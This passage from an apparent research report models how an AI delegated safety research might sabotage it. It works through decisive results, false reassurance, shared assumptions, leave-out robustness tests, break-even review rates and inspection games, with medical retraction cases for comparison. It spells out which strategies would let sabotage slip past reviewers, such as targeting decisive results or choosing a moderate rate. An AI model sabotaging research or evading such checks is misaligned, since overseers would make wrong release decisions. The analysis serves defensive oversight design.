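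Such tests can take fairly few resources. Suppose the company picks three of the nine rejected directions at random and runs ten further pilots on each. If it requires at least six promising results out of ten, it will recognize the best direction 97% of the time and mistake any given poor one for it 5% of the time. The 30 pilots take up 3% of the year's outputs and would reduce an honest program's value by about 2.7%.

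The three randomly selected directions have only a one in three chance of including the best one. Testing all nine would be better here, and would use about 8% of an honest program's value. Random selection is more useful when the list is too long to test in full, or when the company makes many such choices and wants to know how good they are on average. If the AI misdirected every choice and the company tested three of nine rejected directions each time, it would have a 54% chance of finding at least one of the missed directions within two rounds, and a 79% chance within four.

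The AI under suspicion shouldn't run these tests, because it could spoil them in the same way as the original pilots. The tests also can't reveal a direction that the AI never proposed, so the company still needs ideas from other sources. Some directions take years to show their value. For those, further pilots completed by the safety decision at month 12 would show only whether the original pilots were misleading, not whether the research would eventually have been valuable.

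After measuring the loss, the company may still want to know why the AI rejected good research directions, and the pattern of rejections can help show this. An AI with poor taste would probably undervalue good directions in many areas. If it chose well elsewhere but repeatedly rejected good ways to detect deception in models like itself, the company would have a stronger reason to investigate.

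## Counting damage by safety decisions that come out wrong

A false result that changes no decision wastes only the effort put into it and into the work built on it, whereas one that leads the company to release a model it should have held back could destroy everything the program existed to protect. The number of decisions that sabotage changes is therefore a better measure of damage than the number of flaws that remain in the research.

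The count has to include decisions about internal use and later models as well as the release itself, because a false result that makes no difference this year may affect a decision about next year's model. The count still misses some damage. If sabotage keeps a company from learning how to make its models safe, the company may correctly hold all of them back and yet have lost something valuable.

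### Decisions as functions of the evidence

Suppose n results bear on whether to release a model. Let each x be 1 if that result favors release and 0 if it counts against. The decision D, which is 1 for release and 0 for holding the model back, is then a function of the evidence:

D = f(x1, x2, …, xn)

In these terms, a result is decisive if reversing it alone would change D.

If the decision depends on one test, then D = x1, and that test is always the only decisive one. Under a majority rule, the company releases the model if more than half of the results favor it. If 12 results split ten to two in favor, none is decisive, because four results would have to flip to lose the majority. If they split seven to five, each of the seven favorable results is decisive.

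An AI that plans to sabotage a decision based on one test therefore knows from the start which test to target, but under a majority rule it can't be sure which results will matter until most of the evidence is in.

Few companies would use a formula to make safety decisions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an early safety assessment could even be implicit in a survey of research staff. The decision would still be some function of the evidence, but nobody would have written that function down, so it would be harder to tell which results are decisive.

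### Random and targeted placement

At month 12 of the example program, people still believe about 4.3 of the sabotaged results, out of 853 accepted results in all. If the AI chose its targets at random, each of the 12 decisive results has a chance of 4.3/853, or about 0.5%, of being one of them. The chance that sabotage has hit at least one is

1 − (1 − 4.3/853)^12 ≈ 6%

Now suppose that the AI spoils the 12 decisive results instead, which takes 12 of its 20 acts. Each spoiled result has a 50% chance of passing review and then a 43.2% chance of escaping correction until the decision:

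0.5 × 0.432 = 0.216

The chance that at least one of the 12 still stands is

1 − (1 − 0.216)^12 ≈ 95%

The AI has spoiled fewer outputs than before, and reviewers are just as good at catching them, but the risk is 16 times as high. If the company raised the detection rate to 95% for the decisive results alone, each would stand with probability 0.05 × 0.432 = 0.0216, and the risk would be

1 − (1 − 0.0216)^12 ≈ 23%

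Getting it down to 5% would take a detection rate of about 99%.

These figures count a decision as flipped whenever a decisive result contains a surviving flaw, but a flaw might weaken a result without reversing it. If only a quarter of the surviving flaws reversed the result, the three risks would be about 1.5%, 49% and 6%. They would be higher if the AI chose its flaws carefully, because more of the flaws would reverse results.

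Honest mistakes can also make decisive results wrong. Without any sabotage, the same program would have a 26% chance of getting at least one of the 12 wrong. Random sabotage would raise this to just over 30%. A company that had to worry only about random sabotage would therefore do better to spend its money on reducing ordinary mistakes.

The AI doesn't need to know exactly which results are decisive. Suppose it could narrow the candidates to 60 outputs and spread its 20 acts of sabotage at random among them. On average it would hit four decisive results, and the chance that at least one sabotaged decisive result would stand is about 60%.

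The risk also depends on how recent the decisive results are. If all 12 came from the last two months, the risk would be about 41% even with 95% detection, because 85% of the flaws that passed review would still be uncorrected.

### False reassurance and false alarm

Sabotaged evidence can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back (a false reassurance) or to hold back a model it would otherwise have released (a false alarm). These errors don't do equal damage, because the company can end a needless delay once it finds the mistake but may be unable to undo a release.

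They also differ in how hard they are to cause. Suppose the company releases a model only if all 12 tests are clean. The AI can block a safe model by faking a single failure, so attacking all 12 tests gives it the 95% chance of success calculated above. If the model is dangerous and three of the tests would show it, the AI has to hide all three results, and its chance of doing so is 0.216³, or about 1%.

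The table gives the chance of false reassurance under different rules if the AI spoils every result that counts against release. The figures are based on the assumptions that each flaw is caught or missed independently of the others, and that the company learns the true result whenever people catch one.

| Rule for release | Honest results against release | False results that must stand | Chance of false reassurance |
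|---|---|---|---|
| One test decides | that test | 1 | 22% |
| All 12 must be clean | 1 | 1 | 22% |
| All 12 must be clean | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| At least 7 of 12 must be favorable | 6 | any 1 of 6 | 77% |
| At least 7 of 12 must be favorable | 7 | any 2 of 7 | 47% |
| At least 7 of 12 must be favorable | 9 | any 4 of 9 | 11% |
| At least 7 of 12 must be favorable | 12 | any 7 of 12 | 0.6% |

A majority rule is very safe when the evidence is one-sided. When the evidence is close, it is more vulnerable than a rule that depends on one test, because the AI has several chances to change the result. Requiring every test to be clean protects better against false reassurance, but honest mistakes alone could then hold back a safe model up to 26% of the time.

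The protection from several tests depends on the AI needing a separate trick for each. If the same trick hid the danger from all three tests, and reviewers saw through it in either all of them or none, the chance of false reassurance would be 22% instead of 1%.

False alarms are also easier to correct, because a company that wants to release a model has a strong reason to investigate a failed test and little reason to recheck a clean result. If investigating failures raised the detection rate to 95%, an AI that faked all 12 would have a 23% chance of holding the model back. To protect itself equally well against false reassurance, the company would have to examine clean results on its most important tests as thoroughly as it examines failures.

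### Retracted trials in medicine

Medicine has the best data on how often unreliable results change conclusions. Doctors' guidelines draw on systematic reviews, which collect the trials of a treatment, and on meta-analyses, which combine the trials into one estimate. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, looked for meta-analyses that had used any of 1,330 retracted trials. They reproduced 3,902 of these analyses exactly, then recalculated them without the retracted trials.

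| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

About one conclusion in five therefore changed in direction or significance, and one in 25 changed in both. The typical analysis in the study contained a single retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its evidence. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for analyses with ten trials as for those with 20 or more. The direction also changed more often for harms (11.6%) than for benefits (8.0%), partly because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them. Safety researchers often test for rare behavior too, so their conclusions may be similarly fragile.

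More than three-quarters of the retracted trials didn't appear in any of the meta-analyses that the team found, so they had no effect on those combined estimates, though they may have misled people in other ways. A simple count of false results doesn't distinguish these trials from the ones that were included.

The study is better evidence of how much conclusions depend on single trials than of how often those trials were false, so the 20.6% should not be read as the share of conclusions that fraud had falsified. Removing trials with known data problems changed the direction of the effect in 8.5% of analyses, and removing trials retracted for other reasons changed it in 8.0%. If false data had caused most of the changes, the gap should have been larger. Many of the changes may come from losing any trial when an analysis has only a few.

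The effect on actual decisions is less certain. Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews whose conclusions had changed substantially and 157 guideline documents that had used those reviews, but they did not establish how many recommendations would have been different. In a review of drugs for nausea after surgery, removing the retracted trials left three of the 19 trials and reversed the direction of one comparison, but the guideline that cited the review hadn't used that comparison. In a review of two fertility drugs, removing one of the four trials turned an inconclusive difference into a significant one in the opposite direction. A 2019 guideline had drawn on this review when it advised against using one of the drugs alone.

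Retracting a trial doesn't automatically correct the conclusions that relied on it. Of the reviews Xu and colleagues identified, 38% were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

### Two treatments that looked safer than they were

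Hydroxyethyl starch is a solution that doctors gave to critically ill patients to restore blood volume. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Fluid replacement with hydroxyethyl starch increases risk of mortality*, its advantages first appeared in a series of studies by Joachim Boldt, the anesthesiologist with dozens of retracted papers. *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) compared it with other fluids in trials that reported mortality for 10,880 patients. Boldt had run seven of the trials, with 590 patients, or 5.4% of the total.

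| Trials included | Risk of death relative to other fluids | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Without Boldt's seven | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.17 |

The estimate barely moved, but the lower end of the interval rose above 1.00, the value for no difference, so the increase in mortality was statistically significant only without Boldt's trials. Zarychanski and colleagues concluded that the safety concerns were too serious to justify using starch for this purpose.

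Boldt's trials could change this result because the evidence was already close to the threshold. Larger trials by other teams had more influence on the outcome. *Starch Wars* describes a 2008 trial of 537 patients and two 2012 trials with about 7,800 between them. In all three, more patients on starch needed treatment to replace their kidney function, and in one of the 2012 trials, more also died. By 2018, a European Medicines Agency committee had recommended suspending starch solutions across Europe, and *The SSAI fully supports the suspension of hydroxyethyl-starch solutions* (Laake, Tønnessen and colleagues, 2018) endorsed the recommendation. Boldt may have prolonged the dispute, but *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* notes that many people attribute the wide use of starch to successful marketing instead.

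Don Poldermans's research on beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, had a clearer influence on policy. In 1999 his team reported that patients who took them before surgery were much more likely to survive. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how American health organizations then added the treatment to lists of recommended safety practices and judged hospitals by whether they used it. An investigation later found serious flaws in every one of his team's trials that it could examine, including one that used a fictitious dataset. It did not examine the 1999 trial, so nobody has shown whether that one was sound.

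By contrast, in nine other trials with 10,529 patients, 162 patients on beta-blockers died, compared with 129 on a placebo. The combined estimate was a 27% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). The drugs did prevent heart attacks, so they looked useful to anyone who didn't count deaths and strokes. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* cites estimates of one heart attack prevented for every 72 patients treated, one extra death for every 214 and one extra stroke for every 352. Most of this evidence comes from one large 2008 trial, so the case against the drugs also depends heavily on a single source.

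In both cases, the suspect research made a treatment look safer than it was, and later trials by independent teams revealed the harm. A company may decide about a new model before it has such independent results.

### The fragility index

Even a single trial's result can depend on very few patients. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed a way to measure this. They start with a trial that has a statistically significant result. In the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks, they change one patient at a time from "no event" to "event" until the result is no longer significant (p ≥ 0.05). The number of changes is the trial's fragility index.

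In one of their examples, one of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, against nine of 100 on a placebo, which gives p = 0.02. One more heart attack in the drug group would raise p to 0.06, so the fragility index is 1. In another example, each group has 4,000 patients, and 200 on the drug have heart attacks, against 250 on the placebo. The p-value is again 0.02, but roughly nine more heart attacks in the drug group would be needed to make the result nonsignificant.

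Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials in leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. Among the trials that reported how many patients they had lost contact with, 53% had lost more patients than their index, so the missing patients could have changed the result. *Fragility of clinical trials across research fields* found an average index of 4 across 24 reviews of different medical fields.

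Large trials can be fragile too. A trial of intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with suspected heart attacks found a 24% reduction in deaths, with a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

A safety test can be just as fragile. Suppose a company will release a model only if it deceives the user in fewer than ten of 1,000 test conversations, and the correct count is 12. An AI that grades the conversations could get the model released by marking three of the deceptive ones as honest, which is 0.3% of the total. This counts as one spoiled output in the sabotage rate. A reviewer who rechecked 100 of the conversations at random would have only about a 27% chance of seeing any of the three.

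A low index doesn't mean that a result is false, and Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues called for more careful interpretation in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?* (2024). The index also partly repeats the information in the p-value. In the trials that Walsh and colleagues studied, the median index was 3 for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, but 26 for those below 0.001. The index is still useful for thinking about sabotage because it gives the number of records somebody would have to alter.

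### Correct results that add up to a wrong decision

A company can also make the wrong decision when every result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same assumption, such as a particular theory of why models behave as they do, and if that assumption is wrong, all ten fail.

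To see how large the effect can be, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming before anyone tests it, and that a model that isn't scheming always passes. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that the shared assumption is right. A schemer passes each test half the time if the assumption is right, and passes every test if it is wrong.

Averaged over both possibilities, a schemer passes any given test 55% of the time, and each paper reports this correctly. The model passes all ten tests. Someone who treats the papers as independent multiplies the starting odds of scheming, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, by 0.55 ten times:

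0.25 × 0.55^10 ≈ 0.0006

This implies a probability of about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. The correct calculation keeps the two possibilities apart:

0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.025

The true probability is about 2.5%, or one in 41. If the company releases models with less than a 1% chance of scheming, it will wrongly release this one, even though none of the ten papers contains an error.

More research of the same kind wouldn't help. Ten further clean results would lower the mistaken estimate to less than one in 600,000, but the true probability would stay above 2.4% because the shared assumption would be just as uncertain. Two further clean results that relied on two different assumptions, with the same 55% pass rate for a schemer, would lower the true probability to about 0.8%.

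This gives a saboteur a way to reverse a decision while falsifying little or no work. It could propose ten sound studies that share a blind spot, or spoil the one study that was supposed to test the assumption. In the second case, the only false result might not appear in the safety assessment.

Companies may find it hard to identify such connections. Bowkis and colleagues trace them to the agents, to biases that human reviewers share, and to common methods and concepts. They warn that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are. For example, if someone flips two coins and notes whether they matched, none of these three facts alone helps predict another, but any two determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

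Basing the decision on fewer papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent picks the papers, the company has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly. Each study would affect the decision more, making it a better target for sabotage, but having fewer studies would make intensive checking practical. If the example program relied on three decisive results instead of 12 and checked them with 95% detection, the risk from targeted sabotage would be 6% instead of 23%.

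### Remaking the decision without some of the evidence

Flipped decisions can be a useful measure even though nobody can observe them. The company decides once, on the evidence it has, and never sees what it would have decided on honest evidence, but it can find out what it would have decided on less evidence. Xu and colleagues did this when they recalculated meta-analyses without retracted trials, and a company can do it before anyone has discredited a result.

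The company first writes down how it will turn evidence into a decision. It then removes one output, along with any conclusions that require it, and makes the decision again. If the decision changes, the company marks that output for closer checking. Either way, it puts the output back and repeats the trial with the next one. The example program would need 853 trials, which is easy if the decision rule is a calculation. If people make the decision by judgement, the company could instead ask several teams to decide separately, withholding a different part of the evidence from each.

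Removing outputs one at a time misses cases in which several false results support the same conclusion. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 853 results form about 363,000 pairs and 103 million groups of three. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) describes a shortcut that statisticians use for similar problems with large datasets. The shortcut estimates how far each data point pushes the conclusion in a given direction, ranks the points by this influence, and removes the most influential ones until, by these estimates, the conclusion would change.

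Suppose the evidence for release exceeds the company's bar by 3 units, and the three most influential results contribute 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 units. Removing them takes away 3.1 units, so the decision depends on three of 853 results. If the contributions are additive, the method finds the smallest such group exactly. Otherwise it is an approximation that works best for small groups, which are also the ones a low-rate saboteur could have corrupted.

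These groups can be very small. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) shows that removing less than 1% of the data could reverse some conclusions of well-known economics studies, even where the usual measures of statistical uncertainty were small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) applied the idea to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the model that moved into first place had lost to a much smaller one. The top two models were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so their order mattered little, but a safety decision with serious consequences can be just as close.

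Removing a false result can have less effect than correcting it. If the vote is seven to five for release, removing one favorable result leaves a majority of six to five, so the decision stands. But if that result should have been unfavorable, the correct vote is six to six, and the company should hold the model back. The test should therefore reverse results as well as remove them.

The choice of groups matters most when results share an assumption. A company that treated the ten papers as independent could remove any four and still estimate the chance of scheming at about 0.7%, below its 1% bar, so its decision would look robust. But all ten rely on the same theory, and removing them together would bring the estimate back to 20%. A company should therefore also try removing results grouped by shared theory, tool, dataset and AI model. If removing everything that one AI produced leaves almost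 no evidence, the decision depends on trusting that AI.

The test works by removing results, so it misses evidence that never reached the company, such as a worrying result that an AI suppressed or an experiment that it kept anyone from running. The test also can't show whether a decision flipped, but it shows which results could have flipped it, and that is enough to choose which ones to check. If independent reviewers each caught half of the flaws, five of them would together catch 97%. Having five people review each of the 12 decisive results would take 60 reviews, and the program already performs 1,000. The company should run the test after the AI has handed in its work and hide the list of decisive results from the AI, because a saboteur could use the list to choose where to concentrate its effort.

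## The detection rate at which delegation breaks even

A company that knows which results to check most closely still has to decide whether to delegate the research to an AI. Delegation is worthwhile if the sound results are worth more than the damage from sabotage plus the cost of checking. The break-even detection rate, d*, is the rate at which the two sides are equal.

### Value and harm per output

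Let v be the value of a sound output that passes review, h the harm from a sabotaged output that passes, and c the cost of checking one output. An average output is sound and accepted with probability (1 − s)(1 − e)(1 − f), and sabotaged and accepted with probability s(1 − d). Its expected net value is

(1 − s)(1 − e)(1 − f)v − s(1 − d)h − c

Setting this to zero and solving for d gives

d* = 1 − [(1 − s)(1 − e)(1 − f)v − c] / (sh)

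In the example program, (1 − s)(1 − e)(1 − f) is 0.794. If checking uses no resources, the formula becomes d* = 1 − 39.7v/h. When h is below about 40v, delegation has a net benefit even if reviewers catch no sabotage. At h = 100v they must catch 60% of it, and at h = 1,000v, 96%. The example's detection rate of 50% is enough up to h = 79v.

Reviewers who performed at chance, which is close to what Shenoy and colleagues found, would not help here. If they reject 10% of both sabotaged and sound outputs, delegation breaks even at h = 44v, the same as with no review, because they discard good and bad work in the same proportion.

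Checking uses resources. If c is a tenth of v, the required detection rate at h = 100v rises from 60% to 65%, and if c exceeds 0.794v, no detection rate makes delegation worthwhile.

When c is small, the break-even rate depends only on the ratio of h to v. If one kind of research is ten times as valuable as another and sabotage of it is ten times as harmful, both have the same break-even rate. So a task's importance is not in itself a reason to keep it from an AI.

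The formula also assigns honest errors zero value and zero cost, which favors delegation. If each mistake that passes review does harm m, and reviewers catch mistakes as often as sabotage, the formula becomes

d* = 1 − [(1 − s)(1 − e)(1 − f)v − c] / [sh + (1 − s)em]

At h = 100v, a harm of 10v per mistake raises the required detection rate from 60% to 73%. If mistakes were as harmful as sabotage, the required rate would be 93%, because the example program has about five times as many mistakes as acts of sabotage.

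### Harm per wrong decision

The harm h is an average over outputs. To measure harm per decision instead, let H be the harm from one flipped decision. The example program produces sound research worth about 794v in a year, so it breaks even when the probability of a flipped decision times H equals 794v.

| Sabotage | Chance of a flipped decision | Break-even H | The same in years of the program's research |
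|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.9% | about 13,500v | 17 |
| Aimed at the 12 decisive results | 95% | about 840v | 1.1 |
| Aimed at them, with 95% detection there | 23% | about 3,450v | 4.3 |

The last column makes H easier to judge. If the AI targets decisive results and reviewers catch half of its sabotage, the company should delegate only if a wrong release would be no worse than losing 13 months of safety research, and most people would consider releasing a dangerous model worse than that.

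The calculation can also be run in reverse to find the break-even detection rate for a given H. At H = 3,000v, the company can accept up to a 26% chance of a flipped decision (794/3,000). With 12 decisive results, each can have at most a 2.5% chance of containing sabotage that still stands at month 12. Flaws that pass review have a 43% chance of lasting until then, so reviewers can miss no more than 5.8% of the sabotage, which puts the break-even detection rate at about 94%. At H = 10,000v, it is 98.4%. A panel of five independent reviewers with a combined detection rate of 97% would be enough up to about H = 5,300v.

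Honest mistakes can flip decisions too. Counting them lowers the break-even H for random sabotage from 13,500v to about 2,600v. But people would also make mistakes if they did the research themselves, so the lower figure is a fair test of delegation only if it accounts for what people would have done instead.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers have long had to decide how much checking is worth paying for. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simple answer for factories that buy parts, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. Suppose a share p of the parts are defective. Inspecting a part costs k1, repairing a finished product that contains a defective part costs k2, and finding a replacement part costs k. The average cost per part is

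with full inspection: k1 + kp

with no inspection: p(k2 + k)

Full inspection is therefore cheaper if p is greater than k1/k2, and no inspection is cheaper if p is smaller. Inspecting only some parts gives a cost between the two, so it is never the cheapest choice.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit, at 30 cents each. A defective circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, and each television contained 60 circuits, so the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, which is twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

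For research, c replaces k1, h replaces k2 and s replaces p. If a thorough check finds every case of sabotage and costs half the value of a sound output, then at s = 2% the company should check every output whose sabotage would do more than 25v of harm, and no others. With the example's reviewers, who catch half of the sabotage and reject a tenth of the sound work, the cutoff rises to 59v. Under this rule, the company should therefore concentrate its checking on shared tools and decisive results rather than spread the same effort across everything.

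Deming's rule depends on conditions that a research program may not meet. It assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that a defective part always makes the product fail. A safety assessment can look sound despite containing a false result, so h has to include harm that nobody traces to its source. The rule also requires a steady defect rate, and SPC for Excel warns that even a factory following the "no inspection" advice must inspect enough parts to confirm this. An AI that worked honestly until the company relaxed its checks would violate this condition.

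### Sampling a batch

Many factories test a sample and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, works through a plan for batches of 10,000 items. Inspectors test 52 items and accept the batch if three or fewer are defective. Otherwise they inspect all of it and replace every defective item. The share of items that are still defective after this process is the average outgoing quality:

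AOQ = p × Pa × (N − n)/N

Here p is the share of items that arrive defective, Pa is the chance that a batch passes, N is the batch size and n is the sample size.

| Defective on arrival | Batches accepted | Defective afterward | Items inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 2.0% | 253 |
| 6% | 62% | 3.7% | 3,836 |
| 10% | 22% | 2.2% | 7,779 |
| 12% | 12% | 1.4% | 8,854 |

Outgoing quality is worst when 6% of the items arrive defective. Very bad batches fail the sample test, and full inspection then removes their defects. A saboteur that wanted as many flaws as possible to survive would therefore choose a moderate rate, and this kind of sampling provides almost no protection against a rate of 2%.

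Honest mistakes change this result in an unexpected way. About 11.8% of the example program's outputs are wrong for one reason or the other. If inspectors counted both as defects, 88% of such batches would fail, and full inspection would remove the sabotage along with the mistakes. Only about 0.25% of the outputs would then be sabotaged ones that survived. If the AI stopped making honest mistakes, nearly all batches would pass and so would nearly all the sabotage. Honest error hides a saboteur's intent, but it also gives the company a reason to look closely at the work. (The handbook's plan assumes that full inspection is perfect, which research review is not.)

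### Stricter review also rejects sound work

The break-even formula holds f constant while d changes, but reviewers who object more readily will also reject more sound outputs. A stricter standard is worthwhile only if

s × h × (increase in d) > (1 − s)(1 − e) × v × (increase in f)

In the example program with h = 100v, accepting one more percentage point of false alarms is worthwhile only if detection rises by at least 0.44 percentage points. At h = 1,000v, the required rise is only 0.044 points.

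Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of sabotage and rejects 10% of sound work, the reviewers are independent and cost nothing, and one objection is enough to reject an output. The table gives the net value per output at h = 100v.

| Reviewers | Sabotage caught | Sound work rejected | Net value per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | −0.61v |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | −0.04v |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | +0.18v |
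| 8 | 94% | 57% | +0.26v |
| 12 | 99% | 72% | +0.22v |

Delegation becomes worthwhile with four reviewers and is most valuable with eight, when the company discards more than half of its sound research. Each reviewer after the eighth destroys more value than they protect. Having someone confirm each objection before the company rejects the work would improve all of these figures.

If reviewers share blind spots, delegation could fail to break even no matter how many reviewers are added. In the earlier model, where 48% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, undetected sabotage does at least 0.96v of harm per output at h = 100v. That exceeds the value of all the sound work, which is only 0.88v per output even if reviewers reject none of it.

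### What people would do instead

So far the alternative to delegation has been to do nothing, which is worth zero. In practice, the staff and money would go to research by people. Let w be the net value of that research, divided by the number of outputs the AI would have produced. The break-even rate becomes

d* = 1 − [(1 − s)(1 − e)(1 − f)v − c − w] / (sh)

If people completed a quarter as many outputs as the AI, with the same honest error and false-alarm rates and no sabotage, their research would be worth about 203v. That would make w about 0.2v and raise the required detection rate at h = 100v from 60% to 70%. If people could match the AI's output at the same cost, the company would have no reason to accept any sabotage.

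In an Anthropic experiment on automated safety research, the AI agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for their experiments, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those prices, an hour of human review costs as much as about 37 hours of the AI's work, so c may well be the largest expense in a delegated program.

Doing too little safety research can also lead to a wrong decision. Let P1 be the chance of a wrong decision with delegation and P0 the chance without it, counting mistakes and missing evidence as well as sabotage. In the example, delegation is better if

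794v − P1 × H > 203v − P0 × H

If P1 is 40% and P0 is 30%, delegation is better up to an H of about 5,900v. If P0 is at least as high as P1, delegation is better no matter how harmful a wrong decision would be. The sabotage still does damage in that case, but people working alone would leave even more dangers undiscovered.

Carlsmith thinks that situation is plausible. He worries most about a period in which AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. He expects people to run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to be small or companies slow down a great deal. He therefore wants developers to aim first for an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than using human labor alone to align a *superintelligence*, an AI far more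 capable than any person.

His argument is strongest if the company will release the next model whether or not the research is finished. If it would wait, P0 is low and the main downside of not delegating is delay. Bowkis and colleagues similarly distinguish between a company that finds no way to align the next model and one that wrongly believes it has found one. In the first case the company knows it has failed and can hold the model back. A company that has done too little research is likely to know it, but one whose research was sabotaged may not know that anything is wrong.

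### When the AI responds to checking

Until now s has been fixed, but an AI that wanted its sabotage to succeed might sabotage more when checks are rare and less when they are common. Game theorists study this kind of problem with inspection games. The simplest inspection game has two players with two choices each.

For each output, the company either checks thoroughly, at cost c, or accepts the work unchecked. The AI either works honestly or sabotages the output. Assume for now that a thorough check always finds sabotage. The AI gains g from sabotage that gets through and loses L when the company catches it.

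| | AI works honestly | AI sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company: v − c; AI: 0 | Company: −c; AI: −L |
| Company accepts unchecked | Company: v; AI: 0 | Company: −h; AI: g |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always checked, the AI would work honestly, and the company would then save money by not checking. If it never checked, the AI would always sabotage. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

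sabotage rate = c/h

checking rate = g/(g + L)

This sabotage rate is again Deming's k1/k2, the break-even defect rate in a factory. It is also the highest rate at which a strategic saboteur can operate without making it worthwhile to check everything. If c = 0.5v and h = 100v, the rate is 0.5%. The equilibrium rate is lower for outputs whose sabotage would do more harm, because the company has more reason to check them.

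The checking rate depends only on what the AI stands to gain (g) and lose (L). If L is nine times g, checking 10% of outputs is enough to make the AI indifferent. But L is likely to be small if caught sabotage passes for a mistake. Suppose the AI loses 9g only when reviewers recognize the sabotage as deliberate. If they recognize 2% of the sabotage they catch as deliberate, the company has to check 85% of outputs to make the AI indifferent.

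The outcome is worse still when thorough checks can miss sabotage. If they catch 50% of it, checking every output would deter this AI only if reviewers recognized more than 11% of the caught sabotage as deliberate. Recognition therefore affects both how much sabotage the AI attempts and whether anyone investigates its other work.

Committing to a checking rate can help the company. With perfect checks and L = 9g, the company keeps about 0.5v per output in equilibrium. If it instead committed to checking slightly more than 10% of outputs, and the AI believed the commitment, the AI would do best to work honestly and the company would keep about 0.95v. The company would have to keep paying for checks that found nothing, which may be hard to justify to anyone who judges a review team by the sabotage it catches.

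A real AI may not behave like this player. Its aims come from training, it may know little about how often people check, and UK AISI's tests found no spontaneous sabotage. The game mainly shows a risk in using a measured s to decide how much to check, because if a low rate of sabotage leads the company to check less, the rate may rise.

### Fixes that a benchmark can score

Some research tasks are much easier to check than others. The experiment that put the cost of AI researchers at $4 an hour is a good example of one that is easy to check. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to train undesirable behavior out of a language model (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The ten behaviors they studied included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth).

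Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

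(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Another benchmark was kept hidden from the agents to test whether the fix carried over.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal's definition) of the possible improvement. For all ten behaviors, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always did better than the baseline when another AI probed the trained models in open-ended conversations. Optimizing against only one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalized.

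Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviors, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long costs roughly $130 in computation, excluding training hardware. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after a test and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

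This case is favorable under the break-even formula. A useless method gets a low score, so the benchmark rejects it automatically and with little effort. Spoiling 2% of the 150 methods at random would remove three, with only a 2% chance of losing the best one. A spoiled method that the benchmark rejects wastes little more than its half hour of training. For most outputs, therefore, h is probably far below 40v.

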